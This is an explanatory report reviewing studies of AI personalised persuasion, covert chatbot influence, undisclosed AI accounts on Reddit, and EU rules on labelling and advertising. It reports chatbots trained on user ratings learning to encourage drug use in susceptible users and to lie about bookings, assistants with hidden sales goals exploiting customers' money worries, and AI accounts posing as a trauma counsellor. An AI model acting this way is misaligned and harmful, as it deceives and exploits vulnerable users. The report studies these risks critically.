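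Software could already do much of the work of profiling people before chatbots arrived. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that estimate people's personalities from their Facebook likes, card spending or phone data. But people still had to write a different message for each personality type, which took a lot of time. Language models can now write those messages for almost nothing.

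A chatbot with memory may not need a purchased profile of its user. Suppose Marta asks one for cheap packed lunches on Monday, help with a letter to her landlord on Wednesday, and a bedtime story about a girl with two homes on Friday. She has never described herself, but the chatbot can guess that she rents, has little money and shares a young daughter with a former partner. To make this possible, the software only needs to save a summary of each conversation and add it to the model's instructions for the next.

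*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. In the memory group, the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. In the second group it received a profile based on a long survey, and in the third it received no personal data. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. All three groups revealed more about themselves as the days passed, and the number of personal details rose about 60% faster in the memory group than in the group without personal data. The difference was small in absolute terms, and people in the memory group didn't report disclosing more than the others. A chatbot with memory may therefore collect personal data a little faster without its users noticing.

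### The targeting gain

The targeting gain is the effect of matched messages minus the effect of the best single message. Suppose a campaign for a new railway line has two messages, one about jobs (A) and one about clean air (B). The voters fall into two equal groups, and the figures show how many points each message adds to support for the railway.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
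| Everyone gets message A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone gets message B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Each group gets its better message | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| The same, with a quarter of each group misjudged | 5.25 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| Each group gets its worse message | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Either message alone moves voters by 4 points on average, and perfect matching moves them by 5.5, so targeting adds 1.5 points. That gain falls to 0.75 points if the campaign misjudges a quarter of the voters, and to zero if it misjudges half.

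The gain also depends on the two groups reacting differently. If message A worked better for both, tailoring wouldn't help, even with perfect data about the voters. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) cite research suggesting that people of different backgrounds mostly respond to political messages in similar ways. They also cite an earlier study that found an advantage for targeting, but only on some issues.

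Comparing the matched messages with the mismatched ones would give a difference of 3 points, twice the targeting gain. Comparing the matched messages with no message would give a difference of 5.5 points. Both figures would be correct, but neither would measure how much the campaign gained by using its data.

Choosing whom to address can help even if the campaign has only one message. If it can afford to reach half the voters, it can send message A to the first group and move each person it contacts by 6 points instead of 4. Most experiments on AI persuasion don't measure this, because they assign messages to whoever signs up. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes a related criticism of social media research, which mostly reports average effects and can miss effects on the groups a campaign targets.

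### Conflicting experiments

The first experiments gave some support for personalised targeting. Matz and colleagues had GPT-3 write iPhone ads for people with different personalities, such as someone enthusiastic or someone quiet. In the first study, 120 people compared pairs of ads and marked which they found more effective. Extraverts tended to prefer the ad for extraverts. The researchers found a similar match for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. A repeat with 471 people gave the same pattern, with weaker effects.

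Each pair contrasted an ad for one type of person with an ad for the opposite type, so the comparison doesn't show whether a matched ad was better than a good general one, only how it compared with a mismatched one. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political ads matched to personality had a small advantage, and estimated that matching would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. Their study also relied on ratings of how persuasive the ads were, which are a poor guide to how much people change their minds.

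Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions instead. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four policy issues. Some participants read a message tailored to them using up to nine facts, such as their age, education and political affiliation. Others read a message tailored to incorrect facts about them, or an untargeted one. The table shows how many points each kind of message shifted opinions, compared with a control group.

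| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored wrongly | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the correctly tailored messages did no better than the untargeted ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't detectably help either. How effective targeting appears depends on the comparison. In the NATO results, correctly tailored messages did 4.7 points better than wrongly tailored ones but 2.8 points worse than untargeted ones.

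In the railway example, accurate targeting can't make the campaign less persuasive, because the campaign only chooses between two finished messages. When a model writes a new message for each reader, the result can be less persuasive than its general message if it drops its best argument to make room for something about the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have had a crude or mistaken idea of what people in each group believe.

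Teeny and Matz objected that there was no reason to expect targeting based on simple demographic facts to work, but that richer psychological data might. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that demographic facts strongly shape political attitudes and are the data real campaigns have. They agreed that better data or other methods might produce a gain. Teeny and Matz seem to be asking what targeting could achieve, and Hackenburg and Margetts what campaigns could do in 2024. A chatbot that had talked to a voter for months might already have the richer data.

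The most quoted figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents knew six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates with a human who didn't have them. That increase in odds would raise a 40% chance to about 55%.

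That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the data. Without the data, GPT-4 had odds 21.9% higher than the human, though this could be chance. The fair comparison is GPT-4 with and without the data, which gives a 48.7% increase in the odds. The original paper called that difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error. The true effect could plausibly be between a 3% decrease and a 128% increase, so the experiment can't establish that the data helped. It may have been too small, with 150 debates of each kind.

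*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) appeared the month after the correction but repeats the mistake, citing 81.2% as the benefit of personalisation. In its own experiment, everyone who read a persuasive message got a tailored one, so the experiment couldn't measure that benefit.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar problem in the experiments with American, Canadian and Polish voters. In three of them, every persuasive chatbot knew the voter's preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included chatbots without personalisation and found no significant difference. The large British study of 2025 found that personalisation had only a small effect, and Argyle and colleagues found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic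 one.

Experimental results from 2026 are just as mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people short appeals from six cancer charities and let them give away a bonus of ten cents. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were tailored to a very different kind of person, and some were generic. In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals tailored to the reader raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, each appeal tailored to the reader received 13.7% of the bonus on average and each generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

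The same experiments show that misjudging people makes tailored appeals less persuasive. In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's correctly tailored and generic appeals almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, but rated wrongly tailored ones 4.55. With ratings like these, a charity that misjudged even a few readers would do better to send everyone the generic appeal.

Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring could also make an assistant less persuasive. Their 407 participants discussed a fictional flood barrier with an assistant that always used the same arguments. It was less persuasive when it mentioned the person's job, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from them. A warm tone with praise and emojis also made it less persuasive, but the two together were about as persuasive as the plain version. An assistant that says "Let me explain it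 based on your background" may be a poor test of subtler tailoring, since people can see what it is doing.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested personalisation with data that people never put into words. Participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. When the model received these measurements, people moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale than when it didn't. The study had only 24 participants. Along with the measurements, the model received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It didn't get these instructions in the other conversations, so they might explain part of the effect.

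These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different comparisons. Tailored messages do well against mismatched ones or human opponents, but mostly show a small gain or none over a good general message. The kind of data may matter too. Tailoring to personality or bodily signals has given more promising results than tailoring to demographic facts, but mostly in studies that used ratings, weak comparisons or very few people. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same model both kinds of data and test it against its own best general message.

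### Training that singles out susceptible users

A small average gain could hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot manipulated one user in fifty and treated everyone else well, the average across all users in an experiment would barely change.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how training could produce such a chatbot without anyone intending it. Companies have an incentive to train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. The researchers simulated this with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and a second model decided how they would rate the reply. The researchers then trained the chatbot to make highly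 rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle several times.

Most of the simulated users approved of sound advice. The rest, whom the paper calls "gameable", gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage the habit in those users while still giving everyone else sound advice. Responding to everyone in the same way would lose approval from one of the groups, so the model could get the highest score only by telling them apart. It did so from the users' descriptions of themselves, which might suggest that someone depended heavily on the therapist. It could still tell them apart when the descriptions didn't say that the gameable users were gullible.

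The usual remedies helped only partly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour made little difference, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But in a setting where the chatbot had learned to lie about booking tickets, it stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip. The model trained with 2% gameable users showed no change on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because the tests contained few of the cues that set off the behaviour.

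The experiment used only simulated users, who may have revealed their weaknesses more plainly than real people would. The researchers mention the cost of repeating it with real users. Doing so would also clearly raise an ethical problem, because it could mean training a chatbot to encourage someone's addiction. The result is good evidence that the incentive exists and that a model can learn to follow it, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial products.

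More recent work suggests that models may target vulnerable people even without such training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, the assistant recommended the refund every time. With that instruction, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher, although it hadn't been told to use the customer's troubles.

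The researchers wrote two versions of each customer's message, differing by one sentence, such as whether money was tight or not an issue. A salesperson can use either as a reason to buy, so the researchers measured how much the hidden goal increased such appeals in each version and compared the two increases. Across nine openly available models, the goal raised the rate of these appeals by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. The models were slightly less likely to exploit customers who said they knew little about the subject than those who said they knew a lot.

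Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries in this way. The newest Gemini model in the study did this much more than the average open model, by 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money worries. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol showed no such targeting, so providers can apparently prevent it. The study covered only single replies to invented customers and didn't test whether anyone would follow the advice.

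The Code's word "strategic" fits the airline case, where a business has a goal, better than the training experiment, where nobody wanted to influence the gameable users. Those users would have received the same encouragement to take drugs if someone had planned it.

### Ministers, judges and other decision-makers

The Code's entry also covers the targeting of people who make high-stakes decisions, but there is hardly any evidence on this. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, all recruited through crowd-working platforms. Most other persuasion experiments have also used paid volunteers.

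The closest substitute may be the flood barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which members of the public played an official. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. The AI assistant then argued against the experts. In every version of the experiment, most people who had first approved the budget later rejected it, whether or not the assistant tailored its explanations.

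Unlike real officials, the participants had no advisers, no record to defend and no rivals ready to expose a mistake, and they had never heard of the project before. But officials often have to decide on unfamiliar matters after a short briefing. Officials with firm views may be harder to persuade. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat human opponents on topics where people held weak or moderate opinions, but the result for strong opinions was too uncertain to show an advantage.

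Researchers also can't measure the gain from targeting one particular person, such as a finance minister, because the comparison needs one group that gets the tailored argument and another that gets the general one. The best available test would use many people in similar jobs, such as local councillors deciding on an invented planning application.

The three steps of targeting also differ when the target is a minister. A manipulator already knows whom to address and can learn much about the minister from speeches and interviews. Tailoring by hand is also feasible, because a lobbyist can spend weeks preparing for one meeting. Automated writing therefore adds less than it would in a campaign aimed at a million voters. A model might add more if the minister already used it to prepare for meetings, since the minister's prompts would then reveal doubts that nobody else had heard yet. This is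 speculation, but a provider that has to estimate the risk has little else to rely on so far.

### Protected characteristics and the rules on advertising

The Code also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, but targeting people by such a characteristic is often harmless. A clinic that invites only women over 50 to breast screening, for example, selects them by both age and sex. Targeting becomes exploitation when someone uses the characteristic, or a fear connected with it, to manipulate people, as a campaign would if it told only Muslim voters that police would be checking immigration papers at polling stations.

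A model could do this without a database of voters' religions. It could infer someone's religion from a question about working night shifts during Ramadan, so a company would not remove the risk by deleting religion from its records.

Unlike the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people, two other EU laws restrict the use of sensitive data in advertising whether or not anyone is harmed. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Platforms must also label each advertisement, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and explain the main criteria for showing it to that person.

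The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, is stricter. Anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online must have collected the data from the person concerned, with explicit consent for that purpose. The regulation also forbids profiling with special categories of data, even if the person agrees, and targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age. A party therefore can't lawfully buy a list of voters' inferred personalities and use it to decide who sees which advertisement.

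Special categories of data overlap only partly with protected characteristics. Age and sex are protected characteristics but not special categories, while trade union membership is the reverse.

Transparency rules may also achieve less than intended. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political advertisements matched to personality kept their persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act has so far failed to make it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work, and warns that AI could worsen the online advertising market's problems.

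Both laws were written for advertisements, and a chatbot's reply may not be one. The political advertising regulation covers messages from parties in any medium, so it might well apply to a party's own chatbot that adapted its case to a voter's religion. It is much less clear whether it would apply to a general assistant that slanted its answers without a political client. Article 26 covers paid promotion on platforms that spread content to the public, which doesn't obviously describe a private conversation. If Marta's chatbot worked out she was short of money and steered her to an expensive lender, Article 26 would probably not apply. Even if the lender had paid for the recommendation and the chatbot counted as a platform, the article would not forbid the targeting, because a lack of money is not a special category of data.

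## What people notice when an AI tries to influence them

People seem to notice little when a chatbot covertly steers them, and noticing doesn't protect them very well. In a field experiment with 3,160 people, eight weeks of covert arguments made users only slightly more suspicious of a chatbot. A chatbot that argued openly made them far more suspicious but still changed many more minds. The Code of Practice doesn't specify what people would have to detect, which could be at least five different things.

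### Five things to notice

Suppose Ingrid asks her energy company's chatbot whether to replace her old boiler with a heat pump. The company has a warehouse full of gas boilers and has instructed the model to sell them. Ingrid might notice any of the following:

- she is talking to an AI and not to a member of staff;
- the chatbot has an aim, which is to sell her a gas boiler;
- it uses a particular technique, such as quoting a heat pump's running costs for the coldest week of the year;
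- it has tailored its case to her, because her bills show that she is at home all day;
- her own view has changed since the start of the chat, when she wanted a heat pump.

She can notice one of these and miss the others. She may learn from a banner that the chatbot is an AI, and she may well expect a company to try to sell her something, but neither helps her see what is wrong with the running costs. Her own change of mind may be the hardest to notice, because by the end she may feel that she wanted a gas boiler all along.

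### Why suspicion needs a comparison

Suppose researchers ask people whether a chatbot they talked to tried to manipulate them. If 60% say yes about a chatbot that did try, and 50% say yes about one that only answered their questions, then most of the suspicion has nothing to do with manipulation, and the 60% doesn't show that most people can spot it.

Psychologists therefore separate the ability to tell manipulative chats from neutral ones from a general readiness to suspect manipulation. They assume that every chat leaves a person with some suspicion, and that people say yes when it passes their own threshold. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the difference in average suspicion between manipulative and neutral chats, expressed in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely suspicion varies among chats of the same kind.

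Researchers calculate it by converting each percentage into a position on a bell curve and subtracting one from the other:

d′ = z(share who suspect manipulative chats) − z(share who suspect neutral chats)

Here z(60%) is the point on the curve with 60% of cases below it, about 0.25 standard deviations above the middle. The middle is z(50%), or zero, so d′ is about 0.25. A d′ of zero would mean that people can't tell the chats apart, and at 0.25 they barely can. Given one chat of each kind, they would pick out the manipulative one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

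| Suspect the manipulative chats | Suspect the neutral chats | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 5% | 1.12 |

The people in the second row catch nearly every manipulative chat, but only because they suspect almost every chat. Those in the third row miss most of the manipulative chats but are still much better at telling them from the rest.

People's difficulty telling manipulative chats from neutral ones matters more when manipulation is rare. If one chat in a hundred is manipulative, people with the rates in the first row would suspect 6 of the 10 manipulative chats in every 1,000, and 495 of the 990 neutral ones. Only about one suspicion in 84 would be correct. Ingrid is in a worse position than people in an experiment, because she never sees what a neutral chatbot would have told her.

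### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Velez and colleagues included such a comparison in the field experiment they ran on their own chatbot service. After the first four weeks, they randomly divided the 3,160 voters, from California, Florida and South Dakota, into three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant had confidential instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 had an ordinary assistant throughout. The remaining 632 also had an ordinary assistant, but finished with one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

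The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. The covert instruction told the assistant to add one or two sentences about basic income where they fitted naturally, at most once per conversation. If a second model judged that the assistant had forced the subject into its closing paragraph, the software deleted that paragraph before the person saw it.

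There were fewer openings to mention basic income than the researchers expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention, though basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

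| Compared with an ordinary chatbot | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Shift in attitudes to basic income (standard deviations) | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Increase in the feeling that it was biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

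The one-point shift could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. A more sensitive index of three questions showed a barely detectable effect of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

The covert assistant had roughly a tenth of the persuasive effect of the open conversation and caused roughly a twelfth of the suspicion. Hiding the aim doesn't seem to have produced much more persuasion relative to suspicion, although the comparison is loose, because one group rated a service they had used for weeks and the other rated a single chat.

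The average also includes people who had nothing to notice, because the assistant clearly argued its assigned side with only about half of the covert group. If all the extra suspicion came from that half, their ratings would have risen by about 0.25 standard deviations. That is roughly comparable to a d′ of 0.25, the score of someone who suspects 60% of manipulative chats and 50% of neutral ones. Ordinary users may do worse, because the researchers had told all participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information.

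The covert group was also slightly less willing to keep using the service or recommend it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that covert persuasion could make a company lose customers. But the group trusted the service as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The message count is weak evidence either way, since the researchers paid people to have ten conversations a week.

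### Was it weak because it was hidden?

The covert arguments were much shorter than the open ones, with a median of 54 words per conversation that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. The gap between 1 and 21 points therefore doesn't show that a hidden aim makes a chatbot unpersuasive.

A pilot on the same service separates the two explanations better. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a balanced account and had a confidential instruction for the others to argue that social media is good for mental health and never to reveal this aim. The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and had nearly disappeared after nine weeks. A hidden aim can therefore work reasonably well when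 the conversation is about the relevant subject.

Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect what users miss. Covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's replies, so an auditor could send the same questions every week and watch for a change, a comparison Ingrid can't make. An assistant like the one in the experiment, which argued for basic income to its opponents and against it to its supporters, would be harder to catch. The auditor would have to pose as users with known opinions, and averaging the replies across users could hide the pattern.

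### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Everyone in that experiment knew that the assistant was an AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post arguments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum, without users knowing that AI models had written them. People on the forum post an opinion, ask others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

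*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its first results, describes the method. For each post, the software generated 16 possible replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The software then waited, usually about 15 minutes, so that the reply wouldn't appear suspiciously fast. Some replies used only the post. Others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

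According to the summary, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, even though these appeared for four months on a forum whose users enjoy finding fault with arguments. This is weaker evidence that nobody noticed than it seems, because someone may suspect an account and keep quiet. The forum's rules may have encouraged such silence, since the moderators later had to reassure users that Rule 3 didn't stop them discussing the fake accounts. The summary also gives no false-alarm rate (how often users accuse human commenters of being bots) for comparison.

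Reddit's software was better than its users at catching the accounts. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the owners. The filters may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to their writing. The bans may also have left users with fewer comments to be suspicious of.

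People also seem unsure whether single messages come from an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed some participants a political message from GPT-4o without naming its author. Of these, 31% thought an AI had written it, 39% thought a human had, and the rest weren't sure. All the messages came from the model, so we can't calculate d′ from this experiment either.

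Mistaking a person for an AI can harm that person. *RealityTest* (2026) collected Reddit threads in which people weren't sure whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. In one, a user of the dating app Bumble complained that a match had taken them for an AI bot and stopped replying. The collection can't show how common such mistakes are, because the researchers searched specifically for threads about this confusion.

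### Why people condemned the experiment

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the team wrote to them after finishing it. They told users the following month in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), objecting that nobody had asked the users or the moderators for consent. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused. The accounts had also invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to the moderators, the team had switched from the arguments its ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

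The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler calling the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Losing that trust is a harm even if the AI comments did no other, because users who can't tell bots from people can only become more suspicious of everyone.

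The university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal, and at first it argued against suppressing the results. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, and the university then confirmed that the results would not be published. A university spokesperson told Engadget that the researchers themselves had decided not to publish (*Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

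### What the unpublished results can support

The summary reports that 18% of the personalised replies and 17% of the generic ones earned a delta, compared with 9% of those from the specially trained model and 3% of ordinary human replies. It ranks the personalised replies above 98% of the forum's most successful human persuaders.

These rates come from only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts replied to, because the team left out posts that were later deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unconvincing discussion, the rates would be too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. That rate is much lower, but it isn't directly comparable because it counts all comments, not just replies to surviving posts. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*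 adds that the study had no controls for trolls or bots, so some of the users counted as changing their minds may have been other AI models.

The invented identities make the results even harder to interpret. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity or experience for the writer. An AI can claim to be a trauma counsellor whenever that would help its argument, which an honest human commenter can't do. The released comments don't show which model or method produced each one, so nobody outside the team can check whether the replies with false identities earned more deltas.

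The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that AI accounts can argue on a busy forum for months without anyone publicly accusing them of being AI, but poor evidence that they were six times as persuasive as people. The small gap between personalised and generic replies does at least fit the controlled experiments, which mostly found that tailoring made messages little more persuasive.

### Techniques, tailoring and changes of mind

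Researchers have more often asked people whether a chatbot seemed biased or persuasive than asked them to name its technique. The indirect evidence suggests that people don't readily notice manipulation. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the models that promoted the theories as more informative and more collaborative than the models that argued against them. They probably wouldn't have done so if they had spotted invented evidence. People in the contest with expert persuaders were also bad at telling when their partner's claims were false.

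People are probably more likely to notice tailoring when the chatbot does it openly. In the five-day experiment on chatbots with memory, people noticed the personalisation. The forum's users had far fewer clues. A reply that suited a person's age and politics would look like any other good reply, and nothing in it would show that a model had read that person's last 100 posts.

A delta is a public statement by someone who has noticed a change in their own view, so the Reddit experiment counted only the changes that people recognised and were willing to admit. The basic income experiment measured changes whether or not people noticed them, but it didn't record whether they had.

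A test could combine the two by asking people at the end what they had answered at the start. If Ingrid rated heat pumps 70 before the chat and 45 after it, but recalls first saying 48, she has missed most of the change in her rating. This test also needs a comparison group, because people who chatted about something else would misremember their first answer too.

### What Article 50 requires

The most obvious remedy is to tell people when they are dealing with AI or with content it produced. Article 50 of the AI Act has partly required this since 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that further rules cover deepfakes, other synthetic media and some machine-written text, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

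These rules deal with only the first of the five things Ingrid might notice. Her energy company complies by displaying a banner, and it can keep quoting the coldest week of the year. An assistant that covertly argued about basic income could meet the same duty, since its users know it is an AI. Accounts like those on Reddit probably could not, but anyone willing to invent a rape survivor may also be willing to leave out the label.

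### Whether labels reduce persuasion

In 2024, Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labelling a message as AI-written changes how persuasive it is. Each of the 1,601 American participants read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by almost 10 points out of 100, and the labels made no clear difference. Compared with no label, the AI label might have reduced the effect by at most about 1.7 points.

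About 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, so they hadn't just ignored it. But "expert AI model" sounds more impressive than the plain notice a company would use to satisfy the law, and the messages relied on evidence that reads much the same whoever wrote it. The researchers expect labels to matter more for messages that sound human. For example, "as a trauma counsellor, I have seen this many times" is no longer convincing once a reader learns that an AI wrote it.

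Earlier studies disagreed about how much an AI label matters. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, and another in which the label hardly mattered if the message suited the reader's personality. Both experiments measured how people rated the messages, not whether their views changed.

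In a conversation, an AI label could even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's view, but some participants believed they were talking to another human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino argues that people don't bother to defend their position because they see little point in trying to change a machine's mind.

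Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports a similar pattern for political messages. People were more open to the opposing side when they thought the message came from an AI, and more willing to share its arguments. This might be good for political debate, where people often refuse to listen to each other, but it is undesirable in a safeguard against manipulation. People have good reasons to want to know that they are talking to a machine, but the evidence doesn't suggest that knowing this makes them much harder to persuade.

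### Warnings and disclosed aims

Warning people that a chatbot may have been prompted to persuade them works better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The chatbot then argued about housing policy in the first experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the second.

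Without a warning, people moved about 8 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position. Warnings cut this movement by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this did not detectably reduce the movement further. Nobody received this disclosure without the general warning, so it might still help people who haven't read one.

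Part of the reduction could be politeness towards the researchers, since people who have just read about manipulation may not want to admit that it worked on them. The first experiment partly guards against this, because it also measured which of two charities people chose for a $100 donation. It is less clear how long a warning would keep working if people saw it above every chat. Even with the warning, about half of the effect remained. Election chatbots and personality-matched advertisements also stayed persuasive when people knew about the aim or the targeting.

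The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that it protects against political persuasion in particular, but every chatbot in their experiments was trying to persuade. The experiments therefore can't show whether warned people became better at recognising persuasion or just gave less weight to whatever a chatbot told them.

The difference matters to someone talking to an honest chatbot. Suppose a misleading chatbot and an accurate one each move people by 8 points, and a warning cuts both figures to 4. The warning would halve the damage from the first and the benefit of the second, without raising d′. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to give the same warning to people before they talk to a chatbot that corrects their mistakes. Orchinik and Rand suggest testing warnings on helpful persuasion next.

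## Whether influence must be hidden to count as manipulation

Influence probably doesn't have to be hidden to count as manipulation, because people can see what a manipulator is doing and still give in. Some philosophers disagree, and several definitions used in AI research follow them. The Code of Practice also covers open influence, but it places particular emphasis on influence that people "cannot reasonably detect", and it doesn't explain how to apply that standard.

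### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, such as a fear or a mental shortcut. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

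Their main argument is that hidden influence reduces people's control over their own reasons. People can allow for an influence they know about, as a shopper might discount a salesperson's compliments. When the influence is hidden, they act for reasons they can't recognise, and feel "played" when they find out. The definition also clearly separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, since people usually offer reasons or make threats openly.

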